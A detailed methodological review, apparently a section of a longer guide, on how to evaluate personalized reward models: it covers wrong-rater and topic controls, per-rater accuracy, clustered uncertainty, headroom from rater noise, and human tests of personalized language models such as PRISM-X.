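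The same comparison also works for written personas. PRISM participants wrote a sentence or two about what they wanted from an AI before their conversations. Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each generated persona was a strong match for its own participant's statement, and then whether it matched a random participant's. When Llama 70B wrote the personas, 56.1% matched the right participant and about 46–47% matched a random one. The smaller models' personas also matched the right participant more often, but the difference was statistically significant only for the largest model.

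Given the random match rate, 56% is weak evidence that the personas describe individuals. Many people want clear and accurate answers, so a persona that mentions these will fit almost anyone. If we had to decide which of two participants a persona described, and guessed whenever it matched both or neither, we would be right only about 55% of the time.

### How topic can pass for taste

A wrong-rater control can make an effect of topic look like personal taste, because a random stranger's earlier conversations are usually about other subjects. A pooled model already uses whatever the prompt reveals about the person asking. But if someone often asks about running, their adaptation set can also show which answers about running people tend to prefer, and a personalized model can use this without learning anything about the person.

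Choosing strangers who asked about the same things as the rater fixes this. Suppose the model in the example above gets 43 of 60 correct with these strangers' histories. The rater's own history then leads by 3 points instead of 16. It adds 8 points over no adaptation, but 5 of those are available from anyone who talks about the same subjects. The remaining 3 may understate the role of taste, because people with the same interests may also like the same kinds of answers.

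For news articles, Romanova and colleagues assembled artificial histories from other readers' articles, matched to the reader's own history by category and text similarity. Against these histories, the 10.1-point advantage of the reader's own history fell to 0.9 points. They also mention two earlier studies that swapped histories more carefully than at random. Wu et al. (2024) gave a model relevant items from other people's histories, which helped on two tasks and hurt on four. The PRIME system did worse on every measure when given other users' profiles, including those of similar users.

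Topic may also explain why results differ between the two halves of PersonalRewardBench. On Chatbot Arena, each additional comparison from a user raised SynthesizeMe's accuracy by about 0.8 points, but on PRISM accuracy didn't rise in the same way. Ryan and colleagues suggest that additional comparisons in PRISM usually come from longer conversations on the same topic, so they add little new information about the person. The evidence is indirect because each point on the accuracy curves includes only users with at least that many comparisons, and heavy users may be easier to predict.

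Topic and wording can also reveal the correct response in data that researchers construct. *PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to recognize a person's writing style from a sample. The correct response is either another text by the same author or a copy of the sample with up to six words replaced by synonyms. The incorrect response comes from another author or from a language model, which sometimes writes off topic. A useful baseline would be a program that counts the words each response shares with the sample. It would identify the near-copies easily, and it might often identify the author's other texts because they cover similar subjects. The researchers test on authors absent from training, but the standard test set has only five of them.

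Another control keeps the rater's own history and scrambles only the choices in it. Gupta does this by shuffling each person's ratings among the items they rated. The topics and the overall generosity of the ratings stay the same, so a model that relies only on those will make the same predictions as before. For comparisons, the equivalent is to swap the chosen and rejected labels at random, as Poddar and colleagues did when they flipped half of the answers. The prompts and responses are unchanged, so topic can't explain a drop in accuracy.

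Community Alignment allows an equally strong wrong-rater control. Where two people judged several of the same prompts, a researcher can adapt the model to either person's choices on those prompts. The two adaptation sets will contain the same questions and responses and differ only in what each person chose.

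## Accuracy per rater, uncertainty and the room for improvement

A reported gain also depends on how researchers average it. Suppose a test has one heavy user with 100 comparisons and four light users with 10 each.

| Rater | Test comparisons | Pooled model correct | Personalized model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy user | 100 | 60 | 70 |
| Each light user | 10 | 7 | 6 |

Over all 140 comparisons, the pooled model gets 88 right (63%) and the personalized model 94 (67%), a gain of 4 points. But if we average the five raters' individual accuracies, the pooled model scores 68% and the personalized model 62%, a loss of 6 points, and the personalized model is less accurate for four of the five raters.

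Averaging accuracy over raters measures how well a model serves a typical person, which is usually the aim of personalization, while averaging over comparisons measures how often it is right on the dataset's own mix of comparisons. The two averages can differ when people who supply more comparisons are easier or harder to predict. Even in PRISM, the number of ratings per person varies a lot, from 6 to 144 in Raj's data.

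### Minority raters

An average over raters can still hide large changes for individuals. Dong and colleagues compared several methods on eight simulated raters from PersonalLLM, each a public reward model. They call a rater a minority user if the majority's choice matches that rater's choice less than half the time. Rater 8 was a minority user, with a match of 33%. The table gives the accuracy averaged over all eight raters and for three of them individually.

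| Method | Average | Rater 2 | Rater 7 | Rater 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 72% | 82% | 58% | 35% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 72% | 46% | 49% | 81% |
| Separate model for each rater | 81% | 80% | 73% | 71% |
| Shared model with rater embeddings | 84% | 83% | 88% | 57% |

The last method trains one model on everyone and gives it a learned vector for each known rater. It has the best average accuracy, but it is much less accurate for the minority rater than a separate model is. Group Preference Optimization has the same average as the pooled model, but it raised accuracy for rater 8 by 46 points and lowered it for rater 2 by 36. Variational preference learning matched the pooled model's accuracy to two decimal places for all eight raters. Either its predictions did not depend on the rater or the published figures contain a mistake.

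Minority raters have little effect on average accuracy because there are few of them. If they make up 5% of a population, raising their accuracy by 20 percentage points raises the average by only 1 point, so their results should be reported separately.

Researchers should choose this group without looking at the test results. If they pick the raters for whom the pooled model scored worst on the test comparisons, some of those low scores will be due to chance, and almost any other model will seem to help. PRISM has no majority to compare a rater with, because people rarely judged the same responses. Researchers can instead group raters by how well the pooled model predicts their choices in the adaptation sets, then report the gain on their test comparisons.

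### Uncertainty when comparisons come in groups

A model tends to get one rater's comparisons right or wrong together, so an uncertainty estimate that treats the comparisons as independent will be too small.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that allows for this. For each comparison i, let d_i be 1 if only the personalized model is right, −1 if only the pooled model is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of d_i over all N comparisons is the personalization gain, d̄. Its standard error, or typical chance error, is

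SE = (1/N) × √( Σ over raters of [ Σ over that rater's comparisons of (d_i − d̄) ]² )

The inner sum adds up a rater's deviations before squaring them, so deviations in the same direction increase the standard error and those in opposite directions cancel. Miller found that grouping questions by passage made the standard error three times as large on a reading test in which many questions shared a passage, but only 10% larger on another reading test.

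Researchers can also estimate the uncertainty by resampling, a method called the bootstrap:

1. Draw raters at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all of each drawn rater's test comparisons together.
3. Calculate the personalization gain on this new sample.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the gains is the 95% interval.

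*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes this kind of resampling. The interval accounts for random variation in which raters took part, but not for random variation in training, which researchers can measure only by retraining the model.

Suppose a test has 378 raters with 11 comparisons each, 4,158 in total, and the pooled model scores 64%. If the comparisons were independent, the 95% interval would be plus or minus 1.5 points. If the model's true accuracy varies between raters with a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval widens to plus or minus 1.7 points. The correction is small because each rater supplies few comparisons. With 2,000 comparisons per rater, as in Reddit TL;DR, an interval that assumed independence would be about nine times too narrow.

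Now suppose the personalized model scores 66%, which is 2 points above the pooled model. Both models judged the same comparisons and made the same prediction on most of them, so we can estimate the gain more precisely from paired differences. If only the personalized model is right on 11% of comparisons, only the pooled model is right on 9%, and the true gain varies between raters with a standard deviation of 5 points, the interval for the gain is 2 points plus or minus 1.4, which excludes zero. Treating the two scores as separate measurements would widen the interval to plus or minus 2.5 points, which includes zero.

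The same 2-point gain would be too small to detect in a smaller test. With 89 raters, the interval is ±3 points at 11 comparisons each and ±5.4 points at three. Test sets this small are realistic, since PersonalRewardBench, from Ryan and colleagues, has 89 test raters from Chatbot Arena and 378 from PRISM. Most reported gains over a pooled model on Arena are smaller than 5 points. Narrowing the interval to ±2 points with three comparisons per rater would take about 650 raters.

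### How large a gain is possible

A small gain from personalization may mean that the method is poor or that there was little to gain. To tell which, we need to know the headroom, which is the largest gain the data allows.

Let q be the share of pairs on which a rater's true preference matches the majority's. Let e be the rater noise, the probability that the recorded choice is the opposite of the true preference. The best possible pooled model always predicts the majority's preference. It is right when the rater agrees with the majority and records the choice correctly, and also when the rater disagrees but records the wrong choice:

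pooled accuracy = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e

A perfect personalized model knows the rater's true preference on every pair and is wrong only when the choice flips, so its accuracy is 1 − e. Subtracting gives

headroom = (1 − e) − q(1 − e) − (1 − q)e = (1 − q)(1 − 2e)

| Data | q | e | Best pooled model | Perfect personalized model | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied tastes, fairly consistent raters | 0.8 | 0.15 | 71% | 85% | 14 points |
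| Similar tastes, noisier raters | 0.9 | 0.25 | 70% | 75% | 5 points |
| Noiseless simulator | 0.55 | 0 | 55% | 100% | 45 points |

The pooled model is about equally accurate on the first two datasets, so we can't tell from its accuracy which one we have. A gain of 4 points would be less than a third of the possible improvement on the first dataset and most of it on the second. The same gain would be a poor result on the simulator.

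The idea of separating a person's stable opinion from accidental answers comes from work on classifiers. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines a person's primary label as the one they would give most often if asked repeatedly. It uses questions that a dataset repeats, often as attention checks, to estimate how often people change their answers, and then calculates how well any single answer could satisfy everyone. For a well-known test of toxic-comment detection, the best reported score was 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even a classifier that always predicted the raters' combined label would score only 0.73 when measured against individuals' primary labels.

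The headroom formula assumes that the pooled model has learned the majority's preference perfectly and can't guess from the prompt who is asking. Real pooled models learn the majority's preference imperfectly, so a personalized model can gain more than the headroom by correcting errors that affect everyone. The formula also assumes that the personalized model knows the rater's preferences completely, which it can't learn from 5 to 15 comparisons.

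The formula also treats noise as equally common on every pair. People are probably least consistent on close pairs, which are also the pairs where they disagree with each other most. If half the pairs are clear, with q = 0.95 and e = 0.05, and half are close, with q = 0.65 and e = 0.25, the averages are still 0.8 and 0.15, but the headroom is 11 points instead of 14.

Estimates of q can also mislead when few people judge each pair, because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people choosing at random would each agree with the majority 69% of the time. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) raises a similar problem in emotion labelling, where a few annotations per item give a biased estimate of disagreement.

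Some claims about headroom use a different definition. *Personalized RewardBench* reports a gap between the best existing reward model (75.9%) and a language model that reads each user's criteria (98–99%). Those criteria determined which response counted as correct, so the high score mainly shows that the labels are clean, not how much a model could learn from a person's earlier choices.

### Disagreement and gains in three datasets

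Dong and colleagues tested whether gains follow what they call the room for personalization, the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the raters' own consistency. They used data from Personalized Soups, PersonalLLM and the five most active raters in Reddit TL;DR. The table gives accuracy with the largest training sets. The shared model with rater embeddings was the best method in all three cases.

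| | Personalized Soups | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 6 simulated | 8 simulated | 5 people |
| Pairs with any disagreement | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Pairs where at least 30% dissent | 98% | 16% | 27% |
| Raters' agreement with the majority | 51–59% | 33–93% | 81–87% |
| Pooled reward model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Best personalized model | 86% | 88% | 68% |
| Gain | 37 points | 14 points | 4 points |

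The simulated raters never contradict themselves, so the room for improvement is the share of choices that go against the majority. For Personalized Soups, that is between 41 and 49 points. For PersonalLLM, the disagreement figures imply an average of 15 to 26 points. As we would expect, the measured gains are a little below these ranges and rank the datasets in the same order. But three datasets are too few to establish a general relationship, especially when two are simulated.

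Dong and colleagues couldn't measure how consistent the TL;DR raters were, so the room for improvement on that dataset is unknown and may be very small. If all five raters had identical tastes, judged every pair and recorded the wrong choice one time in eight, they would disagree on 49% of pairs, the same as the observed rate. They would match the majority 88% of the time, just above the real raters' range. But these errors would produce strong dissent on only 12% of pairs, so either tastes differ somewhat or errors are much more common on some pairs than on others.

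The pooled model's 64% accuracy on TL;DR is also far below the 81–87% that predicting the majority would achieve, so most of its errors are on preferences that the raters share. A personalized model could gain 4 points by learning these shared preferences better.

All these results are for raters who took part in training, many with thousands of comparisons. Separate models also did well under these conditions, reaching 86% accuracy on PersonalLLM, but with only 1,000 training samples they scored 56% on TL;DR, compared with 59% for the pooled model.

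The study tested new raters only on PersonalLLM. Group Preference Optimization reached 83% with 30 comparisons from a new rater and 85% with 100, matching a separate model trained on all of that rater's data. The pooled model scored 74%, and two simpler methods, borrowing the model of the most similar known rater and briefly fine-tuning the pooled model, reached at most about 75%. Group Preference Optimization adapted quickly, but the raters were noiseless and supplied at least twice as many comparisons as people usually do. It also scored about 50% on the known raters of Personalized Soups and did worse than the pooled model on TL;DR, so its success on PersonalLLM may not carry over to people.

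Dong and colleagues also checked for side effects using RewardBench, a standard test made of response pairs with an agreed better response. Their original reward model scored 92% on safety and 84% on reasoning. After fine-tuning on individual raters from Personalized Soups, the scores fell to 82% and 77%. They call this a "personalization tax" and warn of losses of up to 20%.

Their own figures suggest that personalization isn't the main cause. The pooled model, fine-tuned on the same data without rater identities, fell further, to 70% on safety and 58% on reasoning. The pattern was the same on PersonalLLM, where the separate models scored 88% and 83% and the pooled model 83% and 75%. On TL;DR, the separate models' scores didn't fall. The drop seems to come from fine-tuning on this kind of data, perhaps because a pooled model learns very little from contradictory labels but is still changed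 by them. Any study of side effects needs the pooled model as a baseline too.

### How consistent people are with themselves

The headroom for real raters depends on e, the probability that a rater's choice flips, which researchers have rarely measured. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. If each choice flips independently with probability e, the two choices match with probability (1 − e)² + e², so we can calculate e from the match rate.

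| First choice | Same response preferred again | Implied flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (59%) | 29% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (74%) | 15% |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) | 20% |

At a flip rate of 20%, even a perfect model would predict only 80% of choices, well short of the 90% consistency that Dong and colleagues treat as a likely upper limit. With so few comparisons, the true flip rate could plausibly be between 12% and 31%, and having only ten participants makes it even less certain. Participants could also answer "about the same", and giving that answer the second time seems to count as a change, which would make them look less consistent than they are.

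If the difference between strong and slight preferences holds up, it supports the suspicion that noise is concentrated in close pairs. The researchers therefore tested their reward model only on "much better" choices. The model, which uses the same weights for everyone, predicted 72.8% of these choices by new participants. If the ceiling is about 85%, as a flip rate of 15% implies, personal weights could add at most about 12 percentage points.

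A more basic worry is that some choices don't reflect any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that feedback may not record settled preferences. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions they didn't hold or made them up on the spot. A person may have no view, construct one from whatever comes to mind, misread the task, or have a real preference. Only the last is a safe target for personalization, although a constructed preference can still contain some information. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model could reasonably learn.

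Their evidence from PRISM comes from accidental repeats. In 20% of the 683 cases where a participant rated two nearly identical items, the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical items and attributed 57% to participants having no real view and 32% to views constructed on the spot.

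We can't work out e from these figures. Someone who rates everything 20 points lower on a bad day gives inconsistent scores but may still choose the same response from each pair. The 44 cases were also selected for being inconsistent, and exact repeats are likely to involve greetings and other simple exchanges that few people care about. The study is better evidence that noise isn't always symmetrical. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, the less consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Filtering out noisy raters can therefore change q as well as e.

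Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a richer statistical model meant to absorb this noise, such as one that gives each rater a separate noise level, would still treat a missing opinion and a context-dependent one as the same thing. They also argue that carelessness does not fully explain the inconsistency, because it persisted among people who passed attention checks. Neither argument establishes how common missing opinions are in ordinary comparisons, which they accept is still an open question.

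People can also fail to notice when their choice is reversed. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 participants picked the better of two responses and then explained why. In a fifth of trials, the explanation page showed the rejected response as their choice. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. This suggests many choices are weakly held, but the 91% isn't a flip rate, because participants didn't choose again and the explanation page showed only one response.

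The same study shows that label noise lowers measured accuracy less when it is in the training data than when it is in the test data. When Wu swapped 10% of the training labels, pair accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Random errors in training partly cancel out across thousands of comparisons. Errors in the test labels don't cancel out, so if 10% of them are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 70% will score 66%. A dataset can therefore be good enough to train a reward model but too noisy to show a small personalization gain.

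### Correcting for how people use a rating scale

Raj's correction for how people use PRISM's rating scale improved predicted ratings but left pair accuracy unchanged, and its formula explains why. The method, PEBS, takes the score r from a pooled reward model and predicts rater j's rating as

s = a_j × r + b_j

The offset b_j captures how generously the person rates, and the slope a_j captures how widely they spread their ratings. For two responses, the difference in predicted ratings is a_j × (r_1 − r_2). The offset cancels, and a positive slope can't change the sign. If a pooled model gives two responses 60 and 40, a rater with a slope of 0.5 and an offset of 30 gets predictions of 60 and 50, so the first response still ranks higher. Pair accuracy therefore stays the same unless a slope is negative, which happened for only one of 1,394 PRISM participants.

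PEBS combines each person's own slope and offset with the population averages. The weight on the person's own estimate is

weight = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is how much the true values vary between people and V is the chance error in this person's estimate. V shrinks as ratings accumulate. With Raj's figures for PRISM, the weight on a person's own offset is about 0.5 after five ratings and 0.8 after 20. Someone who seems 20 points more generous than average after five ratings thus gets a correction of about 10.

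Error on PRISM fell by 8.6%, from 25.5 points to 23.3 on a 100-point scale, with an interval of 7.6% to 9.4% from resampling raters. Correcting only the offset reduced the error by 7.5%, so most of the improvement came from learning how generously each person rates. That part of the improvement remained when Raj scrambled the reward model's scores, which removed all information about which response was better, and only the slope's small contribution depended on the real scores.

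Some of the improvement was also specific to the conversation, since holding out whole conversations cut the improvement to 5.9%. The correction made predictions better for 72% of participants and worse for 28%. People with few ratings and unusual habits are at particular risk of worse predictions, because the method moves their estimates furthest towards the average.

A better slope can still make predicted probabilities more accurate by making the model more confident about people who use the whole scale. The average error in these probabilities, measured by the loss used to train reward models, fell by 5.7%. The error hardly changed for the typical pair, so a minority of raters accounted for the improvement.

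Raj also reports that pair accuracy on new participants rose by 9 and 13 points after relabelling the training pairs with corrected scores and training new language models on them. The correction doesn't change the order of a rater's responses, so the gains more likely came from replacing some of the raters' noisy choices with the pooled model's predictions.

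## Whether people prefer the responses that personalization produces

Pair accuracy measures how well a reward model ranks existing responses, but developers want reward models to help produce better responses. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. In reward-guided decoding, the reward model influences each word as the language model writes. In reinforcement learning, the language model trains on the reward model's scores until it writes high-scoring responses without the reward model's help.

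All these methods search for high scores, so they also find responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose 5% of a language model's responses contain flattery, which a particular person dislikes but the reward model scores above everything else. In a random pair of responses, exactly one contains flattery 9.5% of the time, so this fault can lower pair accuracy by at most 9.5 percentage points. But among 16 responses, there is a 56% chance that at least one contains flattery, and the reward model will then pick a flattering response. So more than half the time, a reward model with respectable pair accuracy could pick a response this person dislikes.

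### Pair accuracy and guided writing

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether personalized reward models that rank well also guide writing well. They chose reward-guided decoding because training a separate language model for each user would cost too much. At each step, the language model proposes its most likely next tokens (words or parts of words), and the program picks the one with the highest value of

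log π(token) + λ × r(token, rater)

Here π is the probability that the language model gives the token, r is the personalized reward, and λ is the weight on the reward. A response's total score is the sum of these values over all its tokens. Policy accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which the rater's chosen response has the higher total score.

A reward model can rank a pair correctly and still fail this test. Suppose the chosen response has a total log-probability of −40 and a total reward of 5, while the rejected one has −36 and 3. The reward model correctly scores the chosen response 2 points higher. The guided model's score is the log-probability plus λ times the reward. With λ = 1, the chosen response scores −35 and the rejected one −33, so the guided model ranks the pair incorrectly. With λ = 3, the scores are −25 and −27, so it ranks the pair correctly.

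The table shows results on Reddit TL;DR for raters absent from training, with the largest of three language models.

| Model | Pair accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *LoRe* | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| Separate network for each rater | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Pooled reward model | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| Variational preference learning | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| Language model without a reward | – | 64.6% |

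Only *LoRe* beat the unguided language model. The comparison is not quite fair because Rezk and colleagues average the unguided model's score over tokens but sum the guided scores, which tends to favor shorter responses. They also describe the preferences in this data as simple and binary, so its raters may be unusually easy to tell apart. *LoRe* led the pooled model by 9 points on this data but by less than 1 when Cai and colleagues tested it on TL;DR.

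The researchers used Kendall's tau to compare how the methods ranked on pair accuracy and on policy accuracy. Tau is the share of pairs of methods that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. On TL;DR, tau was between 0.08 and 0.31, so the method with the higher pair accuracy also had the higher policy accuracy in only 54–66% of pairs. On PRISM, tau was between 0.17 and 0.29.

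These figures are imprecise. Each compares only eight methods, and two unrelated rankings of eight methods would often give a tau of 0.3 or −0.3. On PRISM, the researchers saved computing time by using only one test comparison from each of 139 raters, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Noise of that size would lower the measured correlation even if the true correlation were strong.

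The large drops on TL;DR are better evidence, but they may be due more to the decoding method than to personalization. Most of these reward models learned to score complete responses, whereas guided decoding needs a sensible score for every token. This is probably also why the pooled model lost 13 points. Best-of-N sampling avoids the problem by scoring only complete responses, although Rezk and colleagues consider it too slow for everyday use.

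### Texts that users wrote themselves

Policy accuracy still measures how a model ranks recorded responses. To test new responses, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from LaMP, a personalization benchmark. The prompt is a research paper's abstract, and the chosen response is the title its author gave it. The rejected response is the title of a different paper with a similar abstract. In an earlier version, a language model wrote the rejected titles, but simple classifiers could recognize them as machine-written.

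People wrote all the titles, but nobody chose between them, so the researchers infer that each author prefers their own. The rejected title comes from a different paper, so a model can often find the right one by checking which title fits the abstract. A pooled reward model got 85% of the pairs right, which suggests that most pairs require little knowledge of the author.

In the more useful part of the benchmark, a language model writes a title, which is compared with the author's own. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model. ROUGE-1 measures how much the words of two texts overlap, on a scale from 0 to 100.

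| Method | Pair accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model and no examples | – | 45.5 |
| Guided by a pooled reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| Guided by *LoRe* | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| Guided by PReF | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| Guided by variational preference learning | 43.6% | 37.6 |
| Random examples from the author | – | 47.4 |
| Retrieved examples from the author | – | 48.9 |

Reward models that differed by 20 or even 30 points in pair accuracy produced titles of almost the same quality. One likely explanation is that the reward hardly changed the text. The researchers chose λ partly by the quality of the resulting titles, which favors a low value when guidance makes titles worse. If λ is close to zero, both good and bad reward models will leave the language model's titles nearly unchanged.

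The best method used no reward model. It put eight of the author's earlier comparisons into the prompt, chosen for their similarity to the new abstract, and beat the best personalized reward model by 2.9 points. But with a language model of half a billion parameters, adding the examples made the titles slightly worse, and the method beat guided decoding only at 3 billion parameters.

Some of the 2.9 points may not come from the author's style. Any researcher's titles would show the language model what a title looks like, and an author's papers on similar subjects probably share vocabulary with the new title. Choosing similar papers instead of random ones accounts for 1.5 points. The study did not test examples by a different author on the same subject, a comparison that would separate style from topic. Overlap with the original title is also an imperfect measure of preference, since an author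 might like a suggestion that shares few words with it.

The study also shows why a reward model shouldn't be used to evaluate responses it helped produce. The pooled model scored its own guided titles above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although guidance raised their overlap with the authors' titles by only half a point. GenARM, a reward model designed for guided decoding, did the same 99.8% of the time, although its guided titles were slightly further from the authors' titles than the unguided ones were.

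### Responses written to a user's criteria

*Personalized RewardBench* was also designed to predict how useful a reward model will be. Its 2,830 questions and the histories of earlier posts come from users in LaMP-QA, a question-answering dataset. Each question has a list of criteria derived from what the user said they needed. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, wrote one response that follows the criteria and another that avoids them, but the users never saw either.

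Five annotators rated the responses from 1 to 5. On the user's criteria, the chosen responses averaged about 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5. The benchmark is meant to keep the general quality of chosen and rejected responses equal, but the rejected ones scored somewhat lower, though still well. On questions about society and culture, their helpfulness averaged 4.30, compared with 4.97 for the chosen responses. A model could therefore pick many of the chosen responses because they are better answers in general, not because they fit the user's criteria.

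Gemini 3 Flash achieved the benchmark's best score, 75.94%, in one of three subject areas. It had no information about the user, so the score measures how often general judgment happens to agree with the user's criteria. The same model also wrote the responses. When the researchers gave ordinary reward models the user's earlier posts, accuracy fell. It recovered, and often rose above the original level, when a separate model first turned the posts into a list of likely criteria. This suggests that the posts contain useful information that ordinary reward models can't extract on their own.

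To test whether benchmark scores predict better responses, the researchers used each of six reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from a small language model and, separately, to train that language model by reinforcement learning. A larger language model then checked the results against the users' criteria. The correlation between a reward model's rank on the benchmark and its rank in these tests was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. The correlations for the two halves of Ryan and colleagues' PersonalRewardBench were between 0.03 and 0.14.

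The researchers call their correlation strong, but with only six models it would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. They report narrow uncertainty intervals for each model's accuracy, but these don't account for the small number of models. The least accurate of the six on the benchmark came second in both practical tests. The comparison also favors the new benchmark, since the same users' criteria define both its correct answers and the final scores. None of the six models received information about the user, so the result is only weak evidence about whether better personalization leads to better responses.

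The practical tests show that results depend greatly on how a reward model is used. With all six reward models, picking the best of 16 responses improved on the small language model's average. Reinforcement learning produced much larger improvements with two of the reward models, but with two others it made the responses worse than the original model's. The researchers had removed the usual penalty for moving far from the original model, which probably made the reward models' mistakes easier to exploit.

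### Asking the original participants

None of these tests asked a person which new response they preferred. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM's participants back in September 2025, nearly two years after the original study, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each compared four models without knowing which was which:

- **The original model**, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.
- **The pooled model**, the same model fine-tuned on all PRISM participants' preferences.
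- **The personalized model**, fine-tuned on the same data with a learned vector for each participant.
- **The prompted model**, an 8- or 70-billion-parameter Llama model whose prompt contained either the participant's demographic details or a fuller profile, including a summary of their earlier choices.

The fine-tuning used direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats

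β × log( π(y given x) / π₀(y given x) )

as the reward for response y to prompt x, where π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model and β is a constant. Training fits these rewards to the recorded choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, so the language model becomes more likely to write responses like the chosen ones.

In the personalized model, each participant's vector acts as ten extra tokens placed before the prompt. The vector is a weighted mixture of ten shared vectors, and only the weights are specific to the participant, much as in the reward models that put personal weights on shared features. Half of the training objective used the participant's own vector, and the other half used a generic vector intended for people the model has no data on.

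Participants held four sets of conversations, three on the kinds of topics used in PRISM and one on a new topic, their emotional wellbeing. Each time, they wrote one opening prompt, saw all four models' responses and picked a favorite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them and rated each from 0 to 100.

| Model | Favorite first response | Rating compared with the original model | Same, adjusted for length |
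|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 31.8% | +5.78 | +3.26 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +2.54 |
| Original | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −1.96 |

Participants clearly preferred both fine-tuned models to the original. Pooled preferences accounted for three quarters of the personalized model's lead over the original in ratings and two thirds of its lead in first choices. Learning from PRISM's participants as a group helped them individually, even though they often disagree.

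The personal vector added 1.46 points to the rating, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.035 after correction for multiple comparisons). The increase is small compared with the roughly 22 points of variation in a participant's ratings that the model and topic don't explain. The difference in first choices just missed significance after correction (p = 0.054). In the rankings after the full conversation, the personalized model beat the pooled one 51% of the time, with an interval from 49% to 53%. Participants would hypothetically have paid 10 cents a week more for the personalized model, but this difference also just missed significance.

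### Technical failures and length

Some responses failed to appear because of technical errors, and the pooled model had more of these failures than the others. The 1.46-point difference comes from an analysis that keeps the affected conversations and adjusts for the errors. Other analyses in the same study imply smaller differences of about 0.9 points without the affected conversations, 0.7 without any set of four that included one, and 0.4 without any participant who encountered one. The typical chance error is about 0.7, so we can't distinguish any of these three from zero with much confidence. The lead in first choices is more robust. It roughly doubles without the affected conversations and stays about the same in the other two analyses.

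Length explains much of the fine-tuned models' advantage over the original model. Every model was instructed to write about 50 words, but the fine-tuned models' first responses averaged 355 characters, against 306 for the original and 262 for the prompted model. Each additional 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being the favorite. Adjusting for length removed both the pooled model's advantage over the original in the first choice and the prompted model's disadvantage.

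Kirk and colleagues note that the personalized model kept a significant lead over the original after this adjustment for length. They take this as a sign that the personal vectors capture something beyond length. The pooled model is a better comparison for testing that. The adjustment cuts the personalized model's lead over the pooled model in ratings from about 1.5 points to 0.7 and removes its lead in final rankings. Its lead in first choices hardly changes, as we would expect, because the two models' first responses were about equally long.

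The first choices are probably the fairest test. Later in a conversation, people may talk more to a model because they already like it, so adjusting for conversation length can remove part of a real preference.

### What the extra gain can be evidence for

The personalized model's small lead, if real, may come from its training rather than from the vector. The two fine-tuned models were trained differently, and the personalized one may have become slightly better for everyone. Researchers could have checked this by also testing the personalized model with the generic vector and with another participant's vector. The second test would be a wrong-rater control in which people judge new responses, and none of these studies includes one.

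Asking people whether a model feels personalized is not a reliable way to tell whether it is. Participants also picked which first response seemed most tailored to them, and 79% of the time they picked the one they liked best. They picked the pooled model's response more often than the prompted model's, although only the prompted model had a description of them.

The experiment also tests fine-tuned language models, not reward models. A personalized reward model could rank responses better than these results suggest, or lose its advantage when a language model is optimized for high scores. Every participant's earlier choices were in the training data, and a new user would get the generic vector, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a model adapts to someone from 5 to 15 comparisons. Known raters are an easier case. The age of their data made it harder, but perhaps not by much, since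 92% of participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences.

Prompting worked on Pref-LaMP but did poorly in *PRISM-X*, perhaps because the Pref-LaMP prompts contained the author's own titles, while the *PRISM-X* prompts contained a description of the person. Kirk and colleagues also warn that they used fairly small models and didn't optimize the prompts. Larger models may not solve the problem. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), people rated 54.6% of personalized responses no better than generic ones, and even GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged only slightly above the neutral point. Language models acting as judges gave higher ratings than people did, and models that often mentioned a user's details in their own responses also gave higher ratings to responses that did so.

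An average preference rate, like average pair accuracy, can hide differences between people. *UXBench Pro* (2026) reports that expressive users preferred responses based on their profile 62.8% of the time, while users who gave little feedback preferred them only 38.1% of the time. People who say more may be easier to personalize for, and they are probably more likely to supply enough comparisons to be included in a dataset.

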